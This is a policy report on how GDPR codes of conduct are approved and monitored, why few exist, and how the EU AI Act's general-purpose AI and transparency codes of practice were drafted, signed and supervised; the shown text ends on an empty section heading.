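# GDPR codes of conduct as a precedent for the AI Act's codes of practice

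## How a GDPR code of conduct is written, approved and monitored

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), it took effect in May 2018. Article 40 lets an industry association write a code of conduct, a set of detailed data protection rules for its field. Once a regulator approves the code, companies can join it to help show that they comply with the law. The EU's AI Act has a similar instrument, the code of practice, and most leading AI companies signed the first one in 2025. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis written before the AI code was finished, calls the GDPR code "perhaps the closest precedent" for it.

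Both instruments are forms of co-regulation, in which private parties help to write or apply detailed rules under a law and a public authority approves or supervises the result. Under the GDPR, the supervisory authorities, which are the national data protection regulators, have this public role. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and a board of member states have it. Co-regulation differs from pure self-regulation, in which an industry can publish a pledge and nobody outside has to approve the text or check that anyone keeps to it. It also differs from regulator guidance, which the authority writes alone and addresses to everyone.

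The GDPR also provides for certificates, which are closer to codes. A certificate attests that particular data processing meets a set of criteria, whereas a code is a set of rules that a company undertakes to follow, with a standing body that can discipline the company. In practice the two can look very similar. Under the larger of the cloud industry's codes, individual services receive marks that a customer could easily mistake for certificates.

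### From draft to approval

Only a body that represents controllers or processors can submit a code. Controllers decide why and how to use personal data, and processors handle it on their behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, explained the requirements in its *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019). Trade associations are the obvious candidates, but the EDPB also accepts academic organisations and interest groups. The applicant has to show that it understands and represents its sector, for instance by citing the share of the sector's companies that might join. Article 40 of the GDPR lists possible subjects for a code, including fair processing, children's consent, security, breach notices and out-of-court settlement of disputes. A code may cover just one of these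 or nearly the whole Regulation.

The applicant files its draft with the competent supervisory authority. For a code covering several countries it has some choice of authority, and may point to the place where most of the processing happens or to its own headquarters. The authority begins with an admission check. According to the guidelines, the file must contain:

- a statement of the code's purpose and of how it helps to apply the GDPR;
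- the processing, the kinds of organisation and the countries that it covers;
- a way of monitoring members and, outside the public sector, a named monitoring body;
- an account of the consultation held, if feasible with the people whose data are at stake;
- confirmation that the draft respects national law.

A draft code that covers several countries must also be provided in English. If the submission fails this check, the procedure ends and the association has to submit again.

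On substance, the association must then show that its sector has a real need for the code, that the code makes the GDPR easier to apply and more specific, that it contains sufficient safeguards, and that somebody can effectively monitor it. Specificity seems to have been the hardest of these to show. The EDPB notes that unsuccessful applications to its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, regularly just repeated the law. It wants rules that are "unambiguous, concrete, attainable and enforceable (testable)", and stricter ones where the processing is riskier, as with health data or data about children.

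If a code applies in only one country, the supervisory authority there decides alone whether to approve it, then registers and publishes any code it approves. For a code that covers several member states, the lead authority notifies its counterparts and seeks up to two volunteers to review the draft with it. These reviewers have thirty days to comment. If the lead authority intends to approve the code, it sends its draft decision to every authority concerned, and they also have thirty days to respond. The EDPB then gives an opinion on whether the code complies with the GDPR, and the lead authority decides whether to maintain or amend its decision in light of that opinion.

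These time limits apply to nearly everyone except the lead authority, which need only reach its own view within "a reasonable period of time". The EDPB wants associations to talk to the regulator before they file, and afterwards to answer questions rather than keep sending in amendments, so that the examination does not become a negotiation over the text. Much of the work can therefore happen before any time limit starts to run.

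If the EDPB's opinion is favourable, the EDPB sends it to the European Commission, which may give the code general validity across the EU by a formal act. The EDPB also keeps a public register of approved codes. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map by the French supervisory authority, showed only about twenty approved codes in January 2026.

### The monitoring body

Under Article 41, a body with suitable expertise "may" monitor whether a code's members follow it, once the supervisory authority has accredited that body. But Article 40 refers to this monitoring as mandatory, and the EDPB reads the two articles together as requiring it for every code that covers private organisations. Each accreditation covers only one code, but a body can seek accreditation for several.

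The monitor can be an outside firm, but the EDPB also accepts a department or committee of the association that owns the code, provided that it has separate staff and management, controls its own budget and takes no instructions about whom to sanction. The monitor's staff must know both data protection law and the sector. The monitor must vet applicants before they join the code, check on them afterwards and run a complaints procedure open to the public.

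When a member breaks the code's rules, the monitoring body must act at once. The measures listed by the EDPB range from compulsory training and a warning, through a formal notice with a deadline, to suspension or exclusion from the code. The monitoring body informs the supervisory authority of the action it has taken. The authority can still investigate and sanction the member under the GDPR itself.

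The monitoring body is also accountable to the supervisory authority, which can withdraw its accreditation. The body must have a legal form that allows the authority to fine it for neglecting its duties. The EDPB warns that if a code has only one monitoring body, withdrawing its accreditation may suspend or end the code, and members that did nothing wrong would also lose their standing.

Public authorities are exempt from Article 41, so their codes don't need an accredited monitoring body, but they still need some means of checking compliance, such as an existing audit. The EDPB's register, *Codes of conduct*, accordingly lists "N/A" as the monitoring body for a Danish code on how parochial church councils handle personal data in pastoral care.

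### What members gain from joining

Membership serves mainly as evidence that a controller or processor complies with the GDPR or with parts of it, including the duty to keep data secure. It matters most to processors, because Article 28 requires controllers to hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and membership of an approved code can help show that they do. Supervisory authorities also take membership into account when they set fines. Membership does not prove compliance, and the EDPB states that it gives no immunity from sanctions.

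A code can also support transfers of personal data out of the EU. If the Commission has given the code general validity, a company abroad that is not subject to the GDPR may join it and make binding, enforceable commitments, which then count as a safeguard for data sent to the company. The EDPB finished separate guidelines on this use in February 2022. The monitoring body of such a code must have an establishment in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

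### The EU Cloud Code, from draft to operation

The EU Data Protection Code of Conduct for Cloud Service Providers, or EU Cloud Code, was the first code for several countries to complete the whole procedure. According to *New EU Code of Conduct for cloud providers*, a critique by the consultancy Privacy Company, the Commission promised in 2012 that a cloud code would be ready the following year. The Cloud Select Industry Group wrote the early versions under the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR. The data protection authorities severely criticised the draft in 2015, and in a 2018 letter they still saw no added value in it.

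The formal stages were quick by comparison. The cloud companies' general assembly had taken over the text in February 2017, and the file number on the Belgian approval suggests that the Belgian authority opened its file in 2018. That authority sent its draft decision to the EDPB at the end of February 2021. The file was complete on 31 March, and the EDPB gave a favourable opinion seven weeks later, on 19 May, in *Opinion 16/2021 on the draft decision of the Belgian Supervisory Authority* (2021). The Belgian authority approved the code the next day and accredited SCOPE Europe as the monitoring body on the same date, so that the code could begin operating at once, as the authority announced in *The BE DPA approves its first European code of conduct* (2021). The whole process, from the Commission's promise to an operating code, took about nine years, of which the EDPB's own procedure took less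 than three months.

The code covers cloud providers only as processors, that is, when they handle data for business customers. It excludes services sold directly to consumers and anything a provider does with data for its own purposes. Privacy Company finds that the second exclusion makes the code close to worthless, because the code governs the files that customers upload but not the detailed logs that providers collect about how people use the service. This objection is serious, but it is not a ground for refusing approval, because the EDPB allows codes with a narrow scope as long as nobody could mistake them for full compliance.

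Within that scope, a catalogue breaks the code's rules down into "controls", separate points that an auditor can check, and links each of them to the GDPR and to international standards. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 05/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) describes how SCOPE Europe checks them. A company declares a particular service, not its whole business, and chooses one of three levels of evidence, though the rules are the same at every level. At Level 1, the company documents its own measures and SCOPE Europe examines the documents. Level 2 adds outside certificates or audits for some of the controls, and Level 3 requires them for all. After admission, SCOPE Europe checks a sample of the controls at least once a year, so that it covers them all over successive years. It also checks again after a significant change to the service, a customer's complaint or a negative press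 report.

In *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026), the monitor SCOPE Europe describes one such check, of Agentforce, a platform on which customers of the software company Salesforce build and run AI agents. Salesforce explained in writing how it met every control. SCOPE Europe then examined 27 of them more closely, asking for samples and further detail on matters such as subcontractors, transfers abroad and customers' audit rights. For IT security, it verified that Salesforce's ISO 27001 certificate was valid and covered the service. It reports no further in-depth security checks, although its list of examined controls includes four on security. It granted Level 2 for one year. The check was a review of documents and answers, and it depended a good deal on the company's candour and the work of earlier auditors.

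In November 2026 the EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* had 36 entries from 23 companies. The companies included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Alibaba Cloud and SAP, which had ten entries. Thirty-three entries were at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 1. The code's drafters had created Level 1 for smaller providers without the budget for outside audits, though some small firms may have certificates anyway.

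Anyone may complain to SCOPE Europe about a listed service, usually for free and anonymously if they wish. A complaints panel that takes no instructions decides the case. The EU Cloud CoC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain the procedure but include no complaint figures or decided cases, and the public list of services shows no sanctions. The absence of listed sanctions is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the mildest sanction under the code, a formal reprimand, is confidential.

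SCOPE Europe also owns the code it monitors. The EDPB raised no objection, and its guidelines allow the arrangement, but a single organisation has to keep the two roles separate. Members also pay for the monitoring. According to the EU Cloud CoC's *Costs and Prices*, the monitoring body can set its own standard fees, and a company that declares more than fifteen services in one family pays extra for each further five.

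### The CISPE code and its three monitors

A second cloud code went through the EDPB at the same time and handled monitoring differently. CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers, wrote it for companies that rent out computing power and storage, and CNIL approved it in France on 3 June 2021. Members must let customers choose to keep their data entirely within the EEA. Neither cloud code can be used as a basis for transferring data abroad, though the EU Cloud CoC organisation was still developing an additional module for this in September 2026.

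CISPE left the monitoring to outside auditors. CNIL accredited the first, EY CertifyPoint, two weeks after it approved the code, which could not operate until then. In the autumn it accredited two more, the French testing laboratory LNE and Bureau Veritas Italia. The first companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the French provider OVHcloud, declared services in February 2022 (CISPE, 2022). One of the three auditors has to verify each service. AWS reports that EY CertifyPoint successfully audited 112 AWS services in 2025.

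With three monitors, the code could continue if it lost one, and no monitor owns the rules it applies. But if members can choose their auditor, they may prefer a lenient one, and the auditors may come to interpret the same rule differently. Under the EU Cloud Code, SCOPE Europe makes the final decision on whether a service meets an ambiguous control, subject to the powers of the supervisory authorities.

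## Why so few GDPR codes have been approved

In July 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the European Commission knew of only eight approved codes, according to its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation*. Two covered the whole EU, both in the cloud sector, and the other six were national.

The number of approved codes has since risen to at least 31, of which three apply across the EU and 28 each apply in a single country. This count covers the codes visible in the EDPB register between June and November 2026, plus two Spanish codes and a French one documented elsewhere. The register had 39 entries in August 2026 and 41 by 22 November, but seven of them are national requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies, and one German code on credit data appears twice.

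| Scope | Codes | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Whole EU | 3 | cloud services (two codes), service providers in clinical research |
| Austria | 6 | internet access, electricity grids, insurance broking, accountancy, direct marketing, job-integration services |
| Italy | 5 | credit assessment, commercial information, job agencies, telemarketing, business software |
| Germany | 3 | credit bureaus, notaries, water and heat meters |
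| Poland | 3 | hospitals, small medical practices, opinion research |
| Spain | 3 | advertising, clinical research, insurance |
| Netherlands | 2 | IT services, energy grids |
| Portugal | 2 | a port authority, a group of municipalities |
| Belgium | 1 | notaries |
| Denmark | 1 | parish councils |
| France | 1 | retail |
| Luxembourg | 1 | temporary work |

Five codes cover cloud and other IT services, and another five cover credit and insurance. Four cover health and clinical research, and another four cover marketing and opinion research. The map that CNIL updated in April 2026 has only 21 codes because it leaves out most of the Austrian ones and all the Portuguese and Danish ones.

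Part of the increase since 2024 comes from new approvals. Authorities have approved codes for Italian software makers (October 2024), Austrian internet providers (January 2025), temporary work in Luxembourg (August 2025) and French retailers (February 2026). The third EU-wide code, for clinical research contractors, also dates from 2024. But the Commission's figure was already too low when it appeared. At least seven national codes were in place by March 2024: four Italian, two Spanish and the Austrian one for electricity grids, which the EDPB's *Code of Conduct concerning the Protection of Personal Data* page dates to October 2021. The Commission had said that its count was based on the information available to it. Even the corrected total amounts to fewer than four codes a year, with national codes in only eleven of the 27 member states.

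EU-level codes were also scarce under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. The direct marketing federation FEDMA obtained one of the few approvals. Some countries made more use of national codes. In Spain, the drug industry association Farmaindustria entered a code on clinical research in the data protection authority's register in 2009, and the authority approved a GDPR version in February 2022 (Farmaindustria, 2023). The old register also held codes for dentists, Catalan hospitals and a university, none of which has a successor among Spain's three GDPR codes.

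### The cost of monitoring

The Commission's account of the causes comes from businesses and other stakeholders, who blamed burdensome requirements (including the need for an accredited monitoring body), a lengthy approval process and a lack of engagement from the authorities. The most detailed complaint is in SCOPE Europe's *Call for Evidence by the European Commission on GDPR* (2024). SCOPE Europe owns one code, monitors two and would gain from easier approval.

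CNIL's *Code de conduite RGPD* (2025), a leaflet for French companies, explains that members' fees usually cover the first assessment, the application and later audits, and depend on the size of the organisation and the complexity of its processing. SCOPE Europe says some authorities charge "potentially prohibitive" fees for handling approvals and accreditations, though it gives no amounts. It also wants a cap on the monitoring body's liability, since third parties could sue over information that the body has to publish.

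Associations have found ways to limit the expense. One Austrian firm, Austrian Standards plus, monitors three codes, and several associations, including Farmaindustria and the Austrian internet providers, use an internal monitoring body. SCOPE Europe's *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* acknowledges that the work also gets easier with repetition, because much of the paperwork for one accreditation can be reused for the next. The paper described the differences between national accreditation criteria as "rather formal", but SCOPE Europe later, in 2024, listed disparities in those criteria among its most pressing problems.

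Public bodies don't need an accredited monitor, so if the cost of monitoring were the main obstacle, they should have produced many codes. Only four of the 28 national codes clearly fall under this exemption: the two Portuguese ones, the Danish one and the German notaries' code. This suggests that cost isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is far from conclusive because public bodies may have less use for a code.

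Delays in adopting accreditation requirements were a less obvious problem. A supervisory authority must submit its requirements to the EDPB and then adopt them before it can accredit any monitor. The Dutch authority adopted its requirements only in February 2021, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *NL accreditation requirements for GDPR code of conduct monitoring bodies*. Luxembourg's were still a draft when the EDPB (2022) gave its opinion on them. A private association therefore could not have put a national code into operation for nearly three years in the Netherlands and about four in Luxembourg, however good its text was. Adopting the requirements did not guarantee codes either. Ireland and Greece both have requirements in the EDPB register, but CNIL's map has no code from either country.

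### Slow approval and little engagement

The Spanish data protection authority's decision, *Resolución de aprobación de código de conducta*, records that the insurers' association UNESPA filed its code on 5 December 2019. The law firm Pérez-Llorca (2022) dates the approval to 16 June 2022. Approval therefore took two and a half years, even though the code needed the consent of only one authority. The dates don't show how much of this time the authority spent waiting for the association to revise its draft.

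For EU-wide codes, the EDPB must give its opinion within eight weeks of receiving a complete file, a period that can be extended by six weeks. SCOPE Europe complains that authorities overrun the periods the GDPR sets, and that associations often cannot tell which authority is competent. The company is also unsure whether a small linguistic correction to an approved code has to go back to the EDPB. Stakeholders also told the Commission that codes faced long delays when the authorities were discussing the same legal question for a separate set of guidelines.

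Article 40 of the GDPR requires member states, data protection authorities, the EDPB and the Commission to encourage codes of conduct, but most authorities have other pressing work. Together they receive over 100,000 complaints a year, and they told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that a lack of staff and expertise was the main limit on enforcement. Because codes are voluntary and examining one might take years, authorities can easily put them off.

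The uneven spread of codes across Europe fits this explanation, since Austria has six national codes under the same Article 40 that has produced none in most member states. But the strength of the associations could explain the pattern just as well. Branches of the Austrian Economic Chamber, which businesses must join by law, are behind three of the six Austrian codes. These branches have secure funding and can plausibly speak for their whole trade, which voluntary associations elsewhere may struggle to do.

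There is less evidence that the detail demanded of drafts keeps numbers down. The EDPB insists on concrete, testable rules, and CNIL advises associations to start with their simplest processing and add to the code later. SCOPE Europe objects that authorities interpret the GDPR differently and that some want a say in a code's internal governance, but it does not object to detail as such. In an earlier submission, *EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines*, SCOPE Europe and its German parent association, SRIW, even welcomed high standards for monitoring. Such standards also protect an established monitor's market, however, so their support is weak evidence of what a small trade association can manage.

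### What a company gains by joining

Limited expected benefits must also be part of the reason, because companies put up with slow procedures when the reward is large enough. SCOPE Europe calls the GDPR's incentives "highly attractive", but it also reports that several industries began drafting codes and gave up when the burden of the process outweighed the benefits they expected.

To comply with the GDPR, a company needs the same records, security measures and contracts whether or not it joins a code, and it can show them to a regulator directly. Joining adds fees, regular outside checks and the risk of a public suspension. In return, the company gets evidence of compliance that a regulator must take into account but need not accept. Drafting a code also takes years, and the association and a few active members pay for it, while their competitors can wait and join once the code exists.

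In 2021 the Commission adopted a cheaper tool, as it had announced in its 2020 report on the GDPR: standard contractual clauses, a ready-made text for the contract between a controller and its processor. Small companies use them in whole or in part, while larger ones tend to prefer their own terms. The clauses don't fully replace a code, which helps to show that a processor can keep its contractual promises, but they may well be enough for a small firm that mainly needs an acceptable contract. Large firms have their own lawyers and auditors. The small firms that might learn most from a code often lack the resources to join one, and SCOPE Europe acknowledges that many have never heard of codes.

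Certification is another alternative, and CNIL tells companies that it brings equivalent benefits. But businesses make little use of certification either, and they gave the Commission a similar reason, that the process is slow and complex. Both instruments seem to require a demanding procedure and offer only a modest legal advantage in return.

Existing codes tend to be in fields where a code offers a larger advantage. All three EU-wide codes are for processors, which can use a recognised code to avoid answering the same questions for each business customer. Several national codes concern shared databases, such as those of credit bureaus in Germany and Italy and of insurers in Spain. Many companies that use these databases depend on one answer to a disputed question, such as how long they may keep a person's payment record.

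National codes are less useful to a company that operates across borders. DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) argued that purely national codes split the European market and greatly reduce the usefulness of codes of conduct. The association represents the digital industry, so it has an interest in the matter, but later figures support its concern, with 28 of the 31 codes still national.

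### Whether few codes means failure

The number of codes is a poor measure of their effect, because one code with broad coverage can do more than many codes with few members. A chamber of notaries' code may cover a whole profession, and the EU Cloud Code covers some of the largest companies in the cloud market.

Strict approval may also have kept bad codes out. An easier procedure might have let through the 2015 version of the cloud code, which the authorities found seriously inadequate. This is a reason for close scrutiny but not for delay, because a draft doesn't improve while it waits in a queue or while its authors are unsure which regulator should review it.

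Two sets of data would settle much of the argument. The first is the share of eligible companies that have joined each code. Some codes publish lists of members, and these show slow growth from a small base. SCOPE Europe recognised two companies in two months under the Dutch Data Pro Code for IT services, and announced six more in August 2025. The EDPB register gives each code's owner and usually its monitor, but not its members, and the Commission's report counts only codes.

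A useful study of compliance would compare breaches, complaints and fines among code members and similar non-members, before and after joining, because careful companies are probably more likely to join. The authorities have some of the necessary data, since they had imposed more than 6,680 fines by the time of the 2024 report. But the Commission's figures do not separate code members from other companies, and no such comparison appears to exist. The low number of approved codes shows that associations rarely complete the procedure, but it is unknown whether the approved codes have improved data protection.

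### Reform since 2024

In its 2024 report, the Commission called for a more transparent process with clear timelines and urged the authorities and the EDPB to work with associations while the associations draft their codes. The EDPB's strategy for 2024 to 2027 commits it to supporting codes and explaining to stakeholders how to use them. In June 2026 the EDPB opened a contact form for reporting inconsistent interpretations of the GDPR. The form responds to one of SCOPE Europe's complaints, but it covers the GDPR in general and sets no deadlines. CNIL began mapping codes in January 2026 so that companies could find one for their sector (*Certifications and codes of conduct*, 2026). These measures may make codes better known, but they don't change the approval procedure.

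The Commission's proposals to amend the GDPR barely touch the rules on codes of conduct. Article 40 already asks the drafters of codes to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies, and Omnibus IV would extend this to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The separate Digital Omnibus would change the definition of personal data and the rules on breach notices, among other things. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, does not list Articles 40 and 41 among the provisions it covers. A regulation on GDPR procedure that the Commission proposed in 2023 deals with cross-border complaints and investigations. None of the three, as proposed, would set a deadline for an authority to decide on a code or give companies a stronger legal reason to join one.

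## How the General-Purpose AI Code was written and signed

Codes of practice came into the AI Act late. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and on which other companies build their own products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each added such rules to their versions of the Act, but neither version included codes of practice. The Council wanted to extend the duties for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose ones, once the Commission had adapted those duties by a formal act. The Parliament wanted to write the duties into the law itself, and suggested a regular dialogue with developers about good practice.

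### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, circulated an informal paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the term then used for the models behind products like ChatGPT. They asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Sanctions would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of the failures, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). A Parliament official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

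The compromise kept the legal duties and used codes to spell them out. An early version appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council presidency sent to the governments on 28 November. It would have given companies that followed an approved code a presumption of conformity, so authorities would have treated them as compliant unless the contrary was shown. The final Act has no such presumption for codes and, like the GDPR, only lets companies use a code to help demonstrate compliance. The final Act also lets the Commission give a code general validity across the EU and adopt common rules if a code fails, two powers that were missing from the November text.

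The negotiators left no public record of how these changes came about, so the evidence that they borrowed from the GDPR comes from the wording of the two laws. Article 40 of the GDPR requires the authorities to encourage codes that contribute to the "proper application of this Regulation". The same phrase appears in the first paragraph of the AI Act's article on codes, which DATUREX's *Art. 56 AI Act* reproduces. Both laws also let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by an implementing act, a formal decision that a committee of national experts can block.

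The second phrase is the better evidence. It has an obvious use in the GDPR, which national authorities enforce, because a code needs some way to take effect beyond the countries where it began. But the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the usual reasons for such a step therefore hardly apply. A drafter starting from scratch would probably not have thought of it.

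Much of the rest of Article 56 is closer to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission already had to "encourage and facilitate" EU-level codes, with performance indicators and regular reports from participants. The GDPR has no equivalent. It seems to have contributed part of the codes' legal effect, but the idea of a regulator organising the drafting came from elsewhere.

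### The drafting

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions to a consultation that closed on 18 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, while the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) mentions over 1,000 stakeholders.

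Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. The AI Office selected them as unpaid chairs of the working groups. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only the copyright chairs were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and the universities of Montréal and Ottawa. The chairs presented drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, each followed by written comments and meetings. The second draft was almost twice as long as the first, and the third consisted of four separate documents.

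The Act required the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or GPAI Code, to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

A GDPR code belongs to the trade association that writes it. For the GPAI Code, the AI Office planned the process, chose the writers and gave them legal advice. It then assessed the result together with the AI Board, in which the member states advise on the Act. The experts were also freer than a trade association, which can hardly run a code that its own members reject. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright group, writes that the chairs did not need consensus and adopted some rules that many or even most participants opposed.

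The AI Office kept one subject for itself, the summary of training content that providers (the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market) must publish. Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template itself and consulted the participants on it once. As a result, every provider must use the template, including those that reject the code.

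### What the code contains

The final version has 40 measures in three chapters:

- **Transparency:** a standard form on which providers document their models.
- **Copyright:** five measures for complying with EU copyright law, such as using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website can refuse automated copying.
- **Safety and security:** practices for assessing and reducing the risks of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", and for protecting those models against attack.

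The first two chapters concern all providers, and the third only the few that develop the most advanced models.

### Signatures and refusals

The Commission released the first list of signatories, with 26 companies, on 1 August 2025. Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that they included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Some signed without enthusiasm. Google, for example, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

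xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Article 56 allows providers of less advanced models to sign up to the general duties alone. It does not provide for the reverse, a company that accepts the safety chapter and leaves out the other two. The Commission accepted xAI's signature all the same, and the company has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

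Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The company cited legal uncertainties and measures it considered beyond the scope of the Act, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Other large technology companies shared the complaint about scope. The objection is fair in principle, because a code is supposed to explain the Act's duties, not add to them. But refusing to sign did not free Meta from those duties.

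The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies besides xAI. Four are large technology groups: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are known mainly for their models. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. An earlier copy of the page listed 28 companies. Eight names have gone since then and one is new.

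The Commission gives no reason for the departures. None of the eight companies is a leading developer, and some may never have had a model to which the code applied, since companies that may become providers in future can also sign it. Chinese developers are missing from both versions. Alibaba has not signed the General-Purpose AI Code, although its cloud business belongs to the EU Cloud Code.

### Who checks the signatories

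The GPAI Code has no accredited monitoring body like those of the GDPR codes. Signatories answer directly to the AI Office, which under Article 56 should seek regular reports from them on what they have done and the results. Joining is also much simpler. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a senior executive signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. The FAQ mentions no examination of the company beforehand, whereas SCOPE Europe reviews a cloud service before listing it. New signatories don't have to follow every measure at once. The AI Office has promised to treat companies that need more time as acting in good faith. Any signatory may withdraw at any time.

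For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce the duties. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The requests covered the subjects of all three chapters, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

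The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That might be enough to read the reports of some twenty signatories, but the same unit may also have to test models and look into companies that have not signed. The heads of the Parliament's working group on the Act had warned when the code came out that it would depend on the AI Office's ability to monitor it (CADE Project, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

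In January 2026 the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that they would apply the code consistently. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most of them joined. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the members discussed in July 2026 how data on the use of a released model can reveal risks that earlier tests missed. They also discussed clauses that let a company proceed with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

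The Taskforce therefore helps settle what the code means in practice, which is one of the jobs of a GDPR monitoring body. Unlike such a body, it does not vet applicants, hear complaints or suspend members. Copyright holders and civil society groups have a stake in how strictly companies read the code, but they have no seat of their own on the Taskforce because they are not signatories.

### Why the leading companies signed

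The GPAI Code has no more participating companies than the EU Cloud Code, which has 23. Its success lies in its coverage and speed, with most of the leading Western developers signing within a month of publication. The small number of providers largely explains the coverage. The AI Office could hold workshops for them as a group, which no regulator could do with all the organisations that handle personal data.

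Having a fixed start date for the duties also helped. The drafters missed their 2 May deadline, but the duties still began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies needed to know by then how they would comply, and the Commission asked those with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. GDPR codes have no such date, so an association can spend another year on its draft without missing a deadline.

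Because the AI Office ran the process, companies also avoided most of the burdens that discourage GDPR codes. They didn't have to found an association, pay for a monitoring body or wait in a national authority's queue. But because signing was so easy, the signatures are weaker evidence of compliance. Companies on the GPAI list have only promised to follow the code and didn't have to pass a review, as companies on the cloud list did.

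The threat of common rules probably influenced the drafting more than the signatures. Article 56(9), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the Commission to adopt binding rules if no code is ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Companies that feared stricter rules from the Commission had good reason to help finish a workable text. Once an adequate code existed, that threat was gone even for companies that refused to sign. The AI Office's promise of lighter scrutiny is a more direct reason to sign, because only signatories benefit from it.

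### The code on AI-generated content

A second code of practice provides a check on these explanations. It covers the AI Act's Article 50 duties to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and to label deepfakes and certain other material for the public. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency*, independent experts again wrote the text, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began to apply.

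About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and about half of them were small, young companies, according to the European Commission. By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers of AI systems and 219 had signed the section for organisations that use them, so 56 had signed both.

These duties apply to far more organisations than the developers of general-purpose models, so having few eligible companies can't be the only reason organisations sign. Small firms, which often cannot afford to join a GDPR code, signed this one within weeks. That supports the explanations based on a fixed date, low cost and a regulator that organises the process.

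The total of 266 overstates the number of separate organisations that signed, because the advertising agencies McCann and Universal Media each appear seven times, once for each city where they have a signatory office. Even 266 would be a tiny share of the organisations in the EU that publish AI-generated content. A regulator can collect signatures quickly when many organisations are eligible, but a code seems able to cover most of them only when there are few.

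Meta signed the second code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), the company's head of public policy for Europe points out that Meta announced its own approach to labelling AI content in February 2024 and works with other companies on common technical standards. The main worry in the statement is that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people.

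Both codes had the same organiser and a similarly tight timetable, so Meta's decision to sign only the second suggests that a code's content matters too. The second code consisted largely of measures Meta was already taking. Timing could also explain the difference, since the AI Office's enforcement powers were a year away in July 2025 but only days away in July 2026. However, Meta has still not signed the GPAI Code, even though the AI Office can now enforce the duties underlying it, so content is the more likely reason.

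### Access, responsibility and lobbying

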